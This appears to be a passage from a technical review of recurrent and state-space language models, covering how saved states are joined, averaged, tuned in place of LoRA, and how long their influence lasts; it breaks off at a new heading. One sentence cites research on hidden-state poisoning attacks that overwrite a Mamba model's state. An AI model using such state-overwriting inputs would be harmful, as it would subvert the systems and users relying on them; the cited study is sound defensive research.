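Pióro and colleagues measured the effect on 10,000 news texts, each cut into three chunks of 100 tokens. The model predicted the third chunk from different starting states. Joining the states of the first two chunks gave better predictions than averaging them or using the second chunk alone, but reading both chunks in sequence gave the best predictions. The test covered only two short chunks of equal length, and the score measured average prediction quality on ordinary news text, which may depend little on any particular fact in the earlier chunks.

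### Documents with no natural order

A system that answers questions from a collection of documents often retrieves several passages and puts them all in the prompt. Liu, Achille and colleagues (2025), in *PICASO*, proposed storing the passages as states and joining the ones that a question needs. For n passages the rule becomes

h = s_n + A(n) s_(n-1) + A(n)A(n-1) s_(n-2) + ...

where s_i is the state of passage i and A(i) is the product of its gates. The result depends on the order, because each later passage shrinks the earlier ones. In the scalar example, one passage has state 2.9 and gate product 0.81, and the other has state 3 and gate product 0.9. One order gives 5.61 and the other 0.81 × 3 + 2.9 = 5.33.

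Retrieved passages seldom have a correct order, so PICASO joins them in several orders and averages the results, which here gives 5.47. Averaging over all n! orders of n passages takes only about n³ arithmetic operations, because many terms repeat. A faster version averages only the n rotations of one order, takes about n operations, and performed almost identically.

The experiments used Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters. The model predicted the second half of a Wikipedia passage from the first half and up to ten retrieved segments. Compared with using no retrieved text, plain averaging of the segments' stored states improved the prediction score by 8.5 per cent, joining them in one order by 9.2 per cent, PICASO by 10.1 per cent and reading the segments as text by 11.1 per cent. Combining the stored states was on average 5.4 times as fast as processing the text.

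The differences were larger on MSMARCO, a set of search questions with relevant and irrelevant passages. The table gives the prediction loss on the answers, where lower is better.

| What the model starts from | Original model | Fine-tuned on MSMARCO |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 2.42 | 1.79 |
| Passages read as text | 1.42 | 0.65 |
| Plain average of states | 2.04 | 1.20 |
| States joined in one order | 1.56 | 0.68 |
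| PICASO | 1.52 | 0.65 |

According to Liu, Achille and colleagues, the original model did slightly worse with combined states than when reading the text because no sequence of tokens produces such states, so it had not been trained on them. They therefore fine-tuned the weights on states combined by PICASO, which closed the gap. Plain averages still did much worse, but the fine-tuning had not included them.

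The evidence from actual answers is weaker. On OpenbookQA, a multiple-choice test, the model scored 38.8 per cent without retrieved text, 39.9 per cent with PICASO and 40.0 per cent with the text itself. The standard error is about 2.2 points, so the differences are too small to show whether either method helped.

PICASO's database stores states but finds them with an ordinary text-search model, so its experiments don't test State Soup's method of comparing states. *EmbeddingRWKV* (2026) describes a search system that makes more use of the states themselves. It represents documents with trained RWKV states, and its candidate-ranking stage starts from the stored states instead of rereading the documents.

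### Training a model to read averages

Plain averaging can work much better if the model is trained for it. Jafari, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Studying the Soupability of Documents in State Space Models*, using Mamba-2 models of 2.7 and 8 billion parameters. One copy of the model reads each document separately, the software averages the resulting states, and another copy answers the question from the average.

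The main test was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two documents. With three irrelevant documents added, the original 8-billion-parameter model gave exactly the right answer 2.6 per cent of the time from averaged states, and 8.5 per cent when it read the documents as one text. Fine-tuning only the answering copy raised the score from averaged states to 38.8 per cent, and fine-tuning both copies raised it to 47.8 per cent, compared with 49.0 per cent for a model fine-tuned on the joined text. A model fine-tuned on the questions and answers without any documents scored 18.8 per cent, so the averaged states must have supplied many of the facts.

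Averaging the states even worked better than a single pass on some long texts. In one test, the model read about 8,000 tokens of identifiers and values, then had to return the value for one identifier. After fine-tuning, it succeeded 35.55 per cent of the time in a single pass and 48.4 per cent when it read the text in two halves and the states were averaged, possibly because the gates shrink the earliest entries during a long pass, while averaging gives both halves equal weight.

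But the models' scores depended heavily on how many states they had trained with. The model trained on two halves scored 1.45 per cent when Jafari and colleagues cut the same text into 16 parts. Another model, trained on 64 parts, scored 39.75 per cent on 64 parts but 0.10 per cent on 256. Further training on 128 parts raised its score on 256 parts to 37.25 per cent. Averaging 256 states leaves each one with 1/256 of its original weight, so the model has to learn to pick out very weak entries among many others.

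On QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about long stories, a model that averaged four states scored 50.05 per cent, compared with 32.69 per cent for a single pass. Guessing would score about 25 per cent, so some of this advantage reflects the poor score of the single-pass model, which had trained on much shorter passages.

Jafari and colleagues also tried averaging the key-value caches of a transformer, Llama 3 8B. The fine-tuned model answered 0.53 per cent of HotpotQA questions correctly from averaged caches, compared with 48.50 per cent from the text. The two runs used different learning rates, but a gap this large is consistent with how caches differ from recurrent states. Averaging caches mixes entries for unrelated tokens that share a position.

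### Joining states in hybrid models

Joining saved states would let a server reuse a stored document regardless of the text before it. In 2026, two groups built systems that allow this for hybrid models. Both store the attention layers' entries for each document separately, place them one after another and recompute some of them, because the stored entries lack information from the preceding documents.

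Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hypic*, save each state together with the product of the gates. They also calculate the effect of adding states without using this product. For a layer with a constant gate of 1 − 1/1024, a second document of 256 tokens should shrink the first document's state by 22 per cent, but plain addition leaves it unchanged. With a gate of 1 − 1/32, almost nothing of the first document's state should remain. For Gated DeltaNet, the saved product is a matrix. In Qwen3.5-4B it would be as large as the state itself, so saving it would roughly double the storage for the recurrent layers.

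Across four hybrid models and five workloads, Hypic produced the first token 3.25 times as fast as prefix caching on average. Its task scores differed from those of full recomputation by an average of 1.71 points.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *LinearKV*, question whether the joining is necessary. They cut each text into chunks of 512 tokens and compared the joining rule with a much cruder method, which keeps only the last chunk's recurrent state. In both cases the model then reprocessed about 20 per cent of the tokens. The methods tied on two Gated DeltaNet hybrids, but joining did much worse on Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, a Mamba-2 hybrid. Under one rule for choosing which tokens to reprocess, joining kept 46.6 per cent of the quality of a full pass, compared with 86.8 per cent for the last chunk's state alone.

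They compared the joined states with the true ones layer by layer. In the first layer the error was about 1 per cent, roughly what rounding and the missing convolution inputs would cause. In one deep layer of Granite the error was about twice the size of the true state. Every chunk adds a new error because its higher layers did not receive the earlier context, and the joining rule carries the old errors forward. Mamba-2 can only shrink the old errors by a common factor, while Gated DeltaNet can also erase them in particular directions. This explanation fits the three models, but only one of them uses Mamba-2. PICASO's joined states worked well in a purely recurrent Mamba-2 model with up to ten short segments, so the collapse may also depend on the number of chunks or on the attention layers.

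Keeping the state of a randomly chosen chunk worked as well as keeping the last chunk's, so the starting recurrent state probably did not supply most of the answers in these tests. The attention layers still had entries for every chunk, and the reprocessed tokens were another source of facts. Good scores from a hybrid that joins its states are therefore weak evidence that the joined state holds the documents' contents.

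### Keeping the states separate

Another option is to leave the states uncombined until the model needs them. Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Caching*, trained recurrent models that save a state at the end of each segment of a text and consult all the saved states at every later token. For a query q, the layer's output is

y = g_1 M_1 q + g_2 M_2 q + ... + g_s M_s q

M_1 to M_s are the states of the segments, and the weights g depend on how closely the current token matches each segment. Because the weights change with every token, a question about the third segment can draw mostly on M_3. If the weights were constant, the layer could add up all the matrices in advance, leaving a single state of fixed size. One version uses only the states of the few segments that match best.

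The saved states improved the recurrent models on long texts, but transformers were still the most accurate at recall. Storage grows with the number of segments, and so does the computation for each new token in versions that use every saved state.

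## Can training the starting state replace fine-tuning the weights?

Developers usually adapt a language model to a task by fine-tuning, which means training its weights further on examples of the task. State tuning trains only the starting state and leaves every weight fixed. With small training sets, it has matched or beaten LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, in two hybrid models and a small music model. In studies with thousands of examples, training weights usually gave better results. *Adaptable Symbolic Music Infilling with MIDI-RWKV* (Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier, 2025) traces the idea of state tuning to experiments with small recurrent networks in the 1990s.

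### How the training works

Each training example consists of a prompt and the completion that the model should give. Training repeats four steps.

1. Load the current candidate for the starting state, which is normally all zeros at first.
2. Run the frozen model over the prompt and the desired completion.
3. Measure how much probability the model gave to each token of the completion.
4. Calculate how a small change to each number in the starting state would affect the error, and change the numbers so as to reduce it.

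The calculation in step 4 works backwards through every token and layer, as in ordinary training, but the software then changes only the starting state.

Suppose the scalar layer from the earlier examples, with a gate of 0.9 and inputs 1, 2 and 3, should end at 7. Starting from zero, it ends at 5.61, which is 1.39 too low. A starting value s adds 0.729s to the final state, because the gate multiplies it by 0.9 three times. If the error is the square of the shortfall, its slope at s = 0 is -2 × 0.729 × 1.39 = -2.03. Raising s by half the size of the slope gives s = 1.01 and a final state of 6.35. Further steps bring s to 1.91 and the final state to 7. A real starting state has to suit many examples, so training adjusts its numbers to lower the average error.

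Young's version, S0 tuning, minimises this loss:

L(S_0) = (1/N) Σ CE(y_i, f(x_i; αS_0)) + λ Σ ||S_0||²

Each of the N examples has a prompt x_i and a completion y_i. The frozen model is f, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives the completion's tokens low probability. Errors on the prompt's tokens don't count toward the loss. The last term, with λ = 0.0005, discourages large values in the state.

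The model loads αS_0, where α is a scaling factor that the developer chooses. Young used 0.07 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.65 for Falcon-H1-7B. The optimiser, Adam, usually changes each number by about the learning rate at every update, however large the gradient is. Young used a learning rate of 0.001 and 20 training steps. If each step is one update, the numbers in S_0 can reach about 0.02, and those in the state Qwen loads can reach about 0.0014. So α largely determines how far the loaded state can move from zero. On Falcon, Qwen's factor of 0.07 improved the score by only 8.3 percentage points, compared with about 31 at 0.65. A factor of 2.0 made Falcon worse than it was without tuning.

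To train the starting state of a purely recurrent model, RWKV's tutorial recommends a learning rate that starts at 0.01 and falls to 0.0001, although it advises against going above 0.0001 for other kinds of fine-tuning. It also recommends short training texts, starting at 512 tokens. The tutorial doesn't explain these choices, but the gates may explain them. In the scalar layer, a starting value keeps only 0.5 per cent of its size after 50 tokens, so it has to be large to affect a distant token, and errors at distant tokens contribute little to its gradient.

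Training a state for the RWKV-7 model with 2.9 billion parameters takes a modest 8.2 GB of graphics memory, or 4.7 GB with the weights compressed to four bits. Like any state file, the trained state works only with the model that produced it.

### Why a trained prefix acts as a starting state

RWKV's tutorial describes state tuning as the most thorough form of prompt tuning. Prompt tuning puts a few trainable vectors, called virtual tokens, before the text and adjusts them by gradient descent. These vectors don't have to match any word in the vocabulary. Prefix tuning adds such vectors in every layer. Both methods are common with transformers, whose attention layers can access these vectors from any later position.

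A recurrent layer can't look back, so virtual tokens affect later tokens only through the state. Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *State-offset Tuning*, work this out for a layer with fixed A and B. If V virtual tokens, numbered from -V + 1 to 0, come before the text, the layer reaches the first real token in the state

h_prefix = B x_0 + A B x_(-1) + ... + A^(V-1) B x_(-V+1)

After t real tokens, the state is

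h_t (with the prefix) = h_t (without it) + A^t h_prefix

A layer that starts from h_prefix and reads no virtual tokens reaches the same state. In the scalar example, the virtual tokens 4 and 5 leave the state at 0.9 × 4 + 5 = 8.6, so a starting state of 8.6 has the same effect on everything that follows. This also holds when the gates depend on the tokens, because the real tokens produce the same gates in both cases.

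Training the starting state can therefore reproduce any effect that a trained prefix has on such a layer. The reverse is not always true, because a short prefix can only produce low-rank matrices. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of State Space Models* (Galim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion and uses it to explain why prefix tuning works poorly on Mamba.

The equivalence covers only the recurrence. In a complete Mamba layer, a prefix can also leave inputs in the short convolution window, which affects the first few real tokens. In a hybrid model, the attention layers store entries for the virtual tokens and can use them throughout the text, which no starting recurrent state can reproduce. Galim and colleagues' results for Jamba, a hybrid of Mamba and attention layers, are consistent with this. Prompt tuning scored 74.9 per cent on Spider, a test of writing database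 queries, while LoRA scored 69.3 per cent. Prefix tuning inside the Mamba layers alone scored 0.3 per cent, but such a low score suggests that training failed altogether, so the comparison can't show how much the attention layers contributed.

### State-offset tuning

The factor A^t in the equation above shrinks the influence of a starting state with every token. Kang and colleagues designed state-offset tuning to avoid this decay. The layer adds a trained constant h' to the state each time it computes an output:

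y_t = C_t (h_t + h')

The rule that updates h_t stays the same, so the constant offset doesn't accumulate. With an offset of 10, the scalar layer computes its outputs from 11, 12.9 and 15.61 instead of 1, 2.9 and 5.61, but it still passes 5.61 on to the next step. The offset is as large at token 10,000 as at token 1. Kang and colleagues show that the offset is equivalent to a trained virtual token that always comes directly after the latest real token.

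The software has to add the offset at every token. A saved state h_t doesn't include the offset, so a user who reloads the state must also load the offset. In this respect an offset is more like a changed weight than a state file. A simpler variant adds a trained constant directly to the layer's output. In a Mamba model with 1.4 billion parameters, the number of trained values is 0.01 per cent of the model's parameter count for this variant, compared with 0.23 per cent for a full offset or a starting state.

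### Results on Mamba with thousands of examples

LoRA leaves the original weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

Kang and colleagues compared LoRA with the other methods on the original Mamba, often called Mamba-1. They used the 1.4-billion-parameter model for Spider and SAMSum, a chat-summarization dataset, and a 130-million-parameter model for GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Spider scores are the percentage of queries that return the right result. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person.

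| What the researchers trained | Spider | SAMSum (ROUGE-1) | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual tokens before the text (prompt tuning) | 43.6 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| Virtual tokens in every layer (prefix tuning) | 39.7 | 50.6 | 68.6 |
| Starting state | 51.8 | 50.0 | 77.4 |
| LoRA in the recurrent module | 56.3 | 50.5 | 78.3 |
| State offset | 57.4 | 50.9 | 78.5 |
| All weights | 66.2 | 51.2 | 80.5 |

The starting state did much better than either kind of virtual token on Spider and GLUE, which supports the argument from the equations. Kang and colleagues conclude that all state-based methods outperform prompt-based ones, but on SAMSum, prefix tuning beat the starting state by 0.5 to 0.8 points on all three ROUGE scores they report. On Spider, with a Mamba model of 2.8 billion parameters, the starting state scored 59.7, LoRA 63.9 and the state offset 65.0. Kang and colleagues ran each experiment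 once, so the small differences on SAMSum and the state offset's 1.1-point lead over LoRA on Spider are weak evidence of which method is better.

LoRA can score higher than it does in this table. Kang and colleagues applied it only to the module that computes the recurrence. Galim and colleagues, a partly overlapping group, also applied it to the linear projections, the larger weight matrices around that module. This raised LoRA's score to 57.5 on Spider and 81.2 on GLUE. DoRA, a variant that trains the magnitude and direction of the weights separately, reached 60.7 on Spider. The state offset's small lead on Spider disappears when LoRA is applied to the linear projections, and the starting state is about six to nine points behind.

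Galim and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to train the projections. For a simplified Mamba layer, they prove that training one input projection can reproduce any change to the weights that compute B, C and part of the step size. Such training can therefore change what each token writes to the state, what the layer reads from the state and how much of the state it discards. Training the starting state leaves these rules unchanged and can affect a higher layer's gates only through the outputs of the layers below. Once the gates have erased the trained state, the model works as it did before.

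### S0 tuning on hybrid models

In April 2026, Young reported that a trained starting state clearly beat LoRA on a hybrid model. The main benchmark was HumanEval, 164 short Python problems with automatic tests. Young had the untuned model attempt the first 80 problems and kept at most one correct solution to each. This gave about 48 solutions for training. Young tested on the other 84 problems. The models had to answer without first writing out their reasoning.

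| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Falcon-H1-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 48.8% | 40.5% |
| LoRA | 61.5% ± 5.1 | 71.4% ± 2.4 |
| S0 tuning | 72.2% ± 1.7 | 71.8% ± 1.3 |
| State offset | 74.8% ± 3.6 | not tested |

The ± figures are standard deviations across training runs, with ten runs per method for Qwen and three for Falcon. Out of 84 problems, Qwen solved 41 without tuning, about 52 with LoRA and about 61 with S0 tuning. Variation between runs is very unlikely to explain the gap between the two methods. But every run used the same 84 problems, so the ± figures don't measure how much the scores would change with a different set.

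A more serious problem is where Young applied LoRA. On Qwen, LoRA changed weights only in the eight attention layers, while S0 tuning changed the starting state of all 24 recurrent layers. On Falcon, LoRA also changed the input projections of the Mamba-2 part, and the two methods tied. The Qwen experiment therefore compares two parts of the network as well as two methods, and LoRA may have been applied to the less useful one. The tie on Falcon doesn't prove this, because Falcon also has a different kind of recurrent layer and LoRA trained almost five times as many parameters there. Young treats the Falcon result as supporting evidence until someone repeats it with more runs.

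Young tested whether S0 tuning outperformed LoRA because it trained more parameters, 12.6 million compared with 4.7 million. Larger versions of LoRA did worse. A version with 9.4 million parameters improved the score by 2.1 points on average, with one run collapsing to 4.8 per cent accuracy, and a version with 12.6 million lowered it by 15.5 points. All the LoRA versions used the same learning rate and adapted only the attention layers. A lower rate might have prevented the collapses, so the experiment mainly shows that S0 tuning was more stable with these settings.

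The choice of α could also have favoured S0 tuning. Young describes no separate set of problems for choosing it, and may therefore have used the test problems. This probably made little difference on Qwen, where all values between 0.03 and 0.15 worked about equally well, but on Falcon the result depended heavily on α. Young also picked the best of four configurations for LoRA, so LoRA may have benefited in the same way.

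#### What the tuned state changed

The training solutions came from the model itself, so they can't have taught it much new programming. More likely, the tuned state made the model answer more consistently in ways it was already capable of. Larger models in the same family gained more, which fits this explanation. The 0.8-billion-parameter model improved by 2.6 points, a difference that could be chance, and the 2-billion model by 19.0. The 9-billion model rose from 32.1 to 76.1 per cent. It had started below the 4-billion model, which Young attributes to the ban on written reasoning hurting the larger model more. Much of its gain may therefore come from recovering ability that the test conditions had suppressed.

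Adding training examples beyond a small number made little difference. Training on ten solutions raised Qwen3.5-4B's score by 25.4 points on average, but the results varied a lot between runs. Training on 25 solutions raised it by 22.6 points with less variation, and 50 solutions gave no further improvement.

In a separate test, the tuned state also increased the number of problems the model solved in ten attempts, so it did more than make common answers more frequent. Young drew ten random answers to each problem and counted the problem as solved if any was correct. The untuned model solved 69.4 per cent of the problems, the model with LoRA 66.7 per cent and the model with the tuned state 88.5 per cent. LoRA made a single answer more likely to be correct but did not increase the number of problems solved in ten attempts.

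The gains outside programming were much smaller. Scores rose by 4.8 points on MATH-500, which contains competition problems, and by 2.8 points on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems. Young lists only the programming solutions as training data, so these improvements appear to come from a state tuned on code. Scores on Spider, which tests database queries, did not improve. Young suggests that most database queries begin the same way, so a starting state has little to influence. But Kang and colleagues obtained useful starting states for Spider by training on about 6,900 of its examples. Young's result is therefore evidence that a state tuned on Python doesn't help with database queries, but weaker evidence that state tuning can't help with them.

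Young also applied prefix tuning to Qwen2.5-3B, a pure transformer, and its score fell by 13.9 points. This is weak evidence about the value of recurrence, because both the model and the method were different. Prefix tuning on Qwen3.5-4B would have been a closer comparison.

#### What it costs to use

Training a state took about three minutes on one NVIDIA A10G graphics processor. Using it adds no computation per token, since the model just starts from different numbers. LoRA adds none either once it is merged into the weights. The state offset, which scored highest on Qwen, requires an addition at every step. In a direct comparison over ten runs, the offset improved the score by 27.1 points and the starting state by 23.5.

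The state file holds about 2.7 times as many numbers as the LoRA that Young used on Qwen. Tuning only the first eight recurrent layers would reduce the file to a third of its size, and in a single run this worked as well as tuning all 24. The practical advantage of a tuned state is that a server can switch between tasks by loading a different starting state for each conversation, while keeping one copy of the weights in memory. Merging a LoRA changes the weights for everyone who uses that copy. However, the tuned model cannot use a prefix cache filled by the untuned model, because the saved states were computed from a starting state of zeros. The server has to process shared prompts again for every tuned state, as it would for every LoRA.

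### Does the kind of state explain the conflicting results?

According to Young, Galim and colleagues found that LoRA worked better than starting-state tuning on Mamba-1. Young proposes that the results reversed because the two models have different kinds of state. Mamba-1's state has 16 numbers for each channel of a layer, and each evolves independently. A Gated DeltaNet layer in Qwen3.5-4B has a state of 524,288 numbers arranged in matrices, which could represent relations between features. On this view, a starting state below some threshold of expressiveness can't hold enough to compete with changes to the weights.

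The update rules support only part of this explanation. In both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, the old value of each number in the state affects only that number's new value, because the gate just shrinks them all. Gated DeltaNet's erasure step does mix the numbers. Falcon uses Mamba-2, so the relevant difference from Mamba-1 is more likely to be the size of the state than interactions within it.

Kang and colleagues' experiments with Mamba-2 offer a partial test. Judging by the percentages they report, the starting state of the 1.3-billion-parameter model has about 24 million numbers, compared with about 3 million in the Mamba-1 model of similar size. On Spider, training the starting state scored 54.3 and LoRA scored 45.4, whereas LoRA scored higher on Mamba-1. However, LoRA again adapted only the recurrent module, and it may have trained badly in that run, since training only the bias terms also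 scored higher, at 50.9.

The results on DART, which asks a model to turn structured facts into sentences, contradict the explanation. On a 130-million-parameter Mamba-2 model, the starting state scored 65.3 on METEOR, a measure of similarity to reference texts, while LoRA scored 70.3 and prefix tuning 69.2. On Mamba-1, the starting state was less than a point behind LoRA and ahead of prefix tuning. Mamba-2's larger state did not help here. A lack of expressiveness can't be the reason, because some starting state would have reproduced whatever the prefix did, apart from small effects on the first few tokens. Gradient descent didn't find one that worked as well.

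The amount of training data is another possible explanation. Young used about 48 examples, while Kang and colleagues used between about 2,500 and 390,000, depending on the task. LoRA changes how the model processes every token, so it can more easily overfit, or fit the training examples at the expense of new ones. A starting state has a more limited effect, which may reduce overfitting when examples are few but restrict what it can learn when there are many. The collapses of the larger LoRAs in Young's experiment are consistent with this, but the experiment used no more than 50 examples, so it can't show how many LoRA would need to catch up.

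### Evidence from RWKV-7

Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier tested state tuning on MIDI-RWKV, their purely recurrent model with matrix states. The model fills in missing bars of music, has 35 million parameters and uses the RWKV-7 design. They adapted it to pop melodies using only 99 songs and tested it on 810 others. The starting state had about 294,000 numbers. For comparison, they also trained two LoRAs, one with 331,000 numbers and one with 2.7 million.

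One measure compares the pitches in the generated bars with those in the original, where 1 is a perfect match. For gaps of eight bars, the untuned model scored 0.287, the small LoRA 0.302, the larger LoRA 0.310 and the tuned state 0.352. Two more state-tuning runs with different training songs scored 0.350 and 0.348, so the tuned state's advantage at this length looks reliable. The advantage is less certain for gaps of two bars, where the main state-tuning run scored 0.351 and the larger LoRA 0.341, but the other two state-tuning runs scored only 0.332 and 0.337.

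In a listening test, 28 people each ranked four versions of five excerpts, with 1 as the best rank. The original music had an average rank of 2.06, the tuned state 2.36, the untuned model 2.78 and the small LoRA 2.81. The tuned state's lead over the small LoRA was statistically significant, but the test used only ten different excerpts and did not include the larger LoRA. On four further collections of music, the tuned state had the highest average pitch score at every gap length, even when the training set consisted of four waltzes, but results on the other measures were more mixed.

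The repeated runs, extra datasets and human judgements make this one of the more careful studies of state tuning, but its comparison with LoRA is weak. The researchers trained each LoRA once per dataset, with a learning rate of 0.0005, which is five times the maximum that RWKV's tutorial recommends for such methods, although that advice is for larger models. Melodic style may also suit a starting state unusually well, because the model has already learned general musical structure and only has to be steered towards one style. The study is good evidence that state tuning can adapt a model to a style from few examples, but it doesn't show whether a large text model would learn a new skill in the same way.

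*State Tuning* (Liu, Li and Lin, 2025) does not fill this gap, because its table of results is no evidence that state tuning works. The table lists scores for an RWKV-7 model with 7 billion parameters on four standard tests, and ordinary state tuning improves all of them. The score rises from 69.1 to 76.0 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 78.0 to 85.8 on GSM8K. All four improvements are 10 per cent of the untuned score, up to rounding, which the paper describes as a consistent improvement "as designed". According to a footnote, the tests are still in progress and only the untuned model's scores are valid.

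The same paper proposes three extensions, which remain untested for the same reason. The first uses a mathematical transformation to enlarge the state matrices. The second also reduces the correlations between the numbers that the model uses to update these larger matrices, which is meant to speed up training. The third adjusts the state while the model generates text, taking several gradient steps at each token to push the small model's reasoning towards that of a 70-billion-parameter model. A state saved from such a session would depend on the larger model's output as well as the conversation, so replaying the text alone would not reproduce it.

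## How long does a loaded state keep its influence?

Unlike the constant offset that Kang and colleagues add at every token, a loaded state fades as the model processes new text. By the joining rule, what remains of a loaded state h_0 in a single recurrent layer after T tokens is that state multiplied by all T gates:

A_T A_(T-1) ... A_1 h_0

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashQLA*, derive the same result for Gated DeltaNet, where each factor also includes the erasure step.

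Over a long text, tiny differences between gates have a large effect. The table shows how much of the loaded state remains if the gate is the same at every token.

| Gate | After 100 tokens | After 500 tokens | After 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.7% | practically nothing |
| 0.999 | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 95% | 61% |

In practice, gate values change with every token, and a single low value can erase most of the loaded state even if the others are high. If 499 tokens have a gate value of 0.9999 and one has a value of 0.01, less than 1 per cent of the loaded state remains.

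In a stack of layers, the product of the gates understates a loaded state's influence, because higher layers can still carry its effect after the layer that received it has lost nearly all of it. The loaded state changes the first layer's output, and therefore the second layer's inputs and state. Suppose two scalar layers both have a gate of 0.9, and the second layer's input is the first layer's state. If the first layer starts from 10 instead of 0, only 0.05 of that 10 remains after 50 tokens, but the second layer's state, which started from zero in both runs, differs by 2.6.

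The update also doesn't pull an unusual state back to normal, because the gates depend on a layer's input, not its state. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) tested this by adding an error to the state of Gated DeltaProduct, a relative of Gated DeltaNet, while the model tracked the order of three objects. The median error shrank only to 0.44 of its original size, whereas it shrank by several orders of magnitude in networks whose updates depend on the state. The task requires permanent memory, so the model had probably learned to forget very little.

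### Fast and slow heads

In Gated DeltaNet, as in Mamba-2, the gate is e^(-cΔ_t), where Δ_t is the step size and c is a constant specific to each head. In *DAMI*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that c usually starts at a random value between 0 and 16, and the step size, before the token influences it, at a random value between 0.001 and 0.1. A head with c = 8 and a step size of 0.01 has a gate of 0.92, so it loses 63 per cent of its old contents in about 12 tokens. With c = 1 and a step size of 0.001, this takes 1,000 tokens. In the paper's models, which had about 100 million parameters, the gate settings after training still correlated at about 0.93 with their random starting values. How long a head keeps its contents may therefore depend partly on those starting values.

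Trained models contain both heads that forget quickly and heads that forget slowly. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) measured a model with 15 heads, all built the same way. In six of them, the old contents decayed to 37 per cent of their original strength within one to three tokens. In the other nine, this took between 5 and 322 tokens. The slowest head would keep about 21 per cent of a loaded state after 500 tokens.

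Lin and colleagues ran two Qwen3.8 models on texts of 32,000 tokens and recorded how soon the product of each head's gates fell below e^(-10), or about 0.005 per cent. This happened within 8,000 tokens in 66.9 per cent of the heads of the 27-billion-parameter model and 80.7 per cent of those of the 2.4-trillion-parameter model. The threshold is so low that a head decaying at a steady rate and only just reaching it at 8,000 tokens still has more than half of its old contents after 500 tokens. Each head had a typical rate of decay across 24 texts, but the exact rate depended on the text.

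The delta rule adds selective forgetting. Suppose the loaded state is the row (3, 5), and ten consecutive tokens have the key (1, 0), a gate of 0.9 and an erasure strength of 0.5. At each token the first entry keeps 45 per cent of its old value and the second keeps 90 per cent. After ten tokens, 0.03 per cent of the first entry remains, compared with 35 per cent of the second. The gates set an upper limit on how much of the state survives, and the keys in the new text determine which parts decay faster than that limit.

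Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SpectralShift*, measured both effects in a purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet model. They counted the directions in the state that kept at least 37 per cent of their contents between a planted fact and the question about it. They found 1,036 such directions in 18 heads when the distance was 6,535 tokens, and 984 in 15 heads in longer texts, where it was 26,195 tokens. But only about a tenth of the fact's key lay in these directions, and the model's average retrieval score was 8.6 per cent in the shorter texts and 10.1 per cent in the longer ones. Slowing the gates raised the key's share in these directions to 15 and 18 per cent respectively, and the scores to 32.9 and 30.5 per cent. A computed state is limited in the same way, because the text's keys determine where its contents go, whereas training can put numbers anywhere in a tuned state, including in directions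 that last.

Mamba models can also forget unevenly or abruptly. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) found that Mamba recalled the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, helped by a few long-lasting channels. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) describes Mamba-2 models that fail to forget old material when a text is longer than those they trained on. In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) found that some short inputs can overwrite much of a Mamba model's state, and that attention layers only partly make up for this.

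### Facts, instructions and attention layers

Most measurements of how long early text stays usable test whether a model can retrieve a planted fact. In the easiest such test, the standard Gated DeltaNet model that Feng and colleagues trained retrieved the fact 92.6 per cent of the time in texts of 1,000 tokens, 62.0 per cent at 2,000, 32.4 per cent at 4,000 and 13.2 per cent at 8,000, which is twice the length of the longest training texts. When they set the gates' starting values so that the heads covered a wide range of timescales, the score at 8,000 tokens rose to 24.2 per cent, so fast decay must have caused some of the failures. The kind of content also matters. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) tried to reconstruct texts from Mamba's states and found the greatest losses in mathematical tokens, organisation names and non-standard dialects of English.

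We can't infer from these scores how long an instruction lasts. The model needs every digit to return a planted number, but choosing a language is simpler, and even a weak trace of "answer in French" in the state might be enough. The first French sentence also makes the model more likely to continue in French. A fair test would start with the instruction, follow it with unrelated text that contains no replies to imitate, and end with a neutral question. Researchers could vary the amount of unrelated text to measure how long the instruction works without help from earlier answers.

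In hybrid models, recall of facts depends mainly on attention. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched off the attention heads in two RecurrentGemma models and in Jamba-Mini-1.6. Retrieval of a planted fact fell to 0 per cent in all three, even when the prompt contained the text and question twice. Jamba's average score on GLUE dropped by only 6.6 points, but its score on the harder MMLU dropped by about 42. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, converted a transformer of about 1 billion parameters into a hybrid and kept only ten attention heads, or 2 per cent of the total. The hybrid still recovered more than 95 per cent of the transformer's performance on retrieval tasks.

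Hybrid models still rely on their recurrent layers for much of their other processing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training such models, reports that removing the recurrent layers from Qwen3.5 made its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, more than 35,000 times as high, while removing attention made it about 82 times as high. Removing whole layers is a crude test, because the remaining layers never learned to work without them. But together these results suggest that a state file loaded into a hybrid without its key-value cache would lose most of the exact facts in the original text, and might keep more of the text's general influence on language and style.

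Attention also gives a written instruction an advantage over a loaded state. The instruction's entries stay in the cache without decaying, and a layer with unlimited attention can use them at any later token. If a loaded state conflicts with a written system prompt in a hybrid, the state should therefore have less influence relative to the prompt as the text gets longer. None of these experiments tested such a conflict.

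### The tuned state at the end of the prompt

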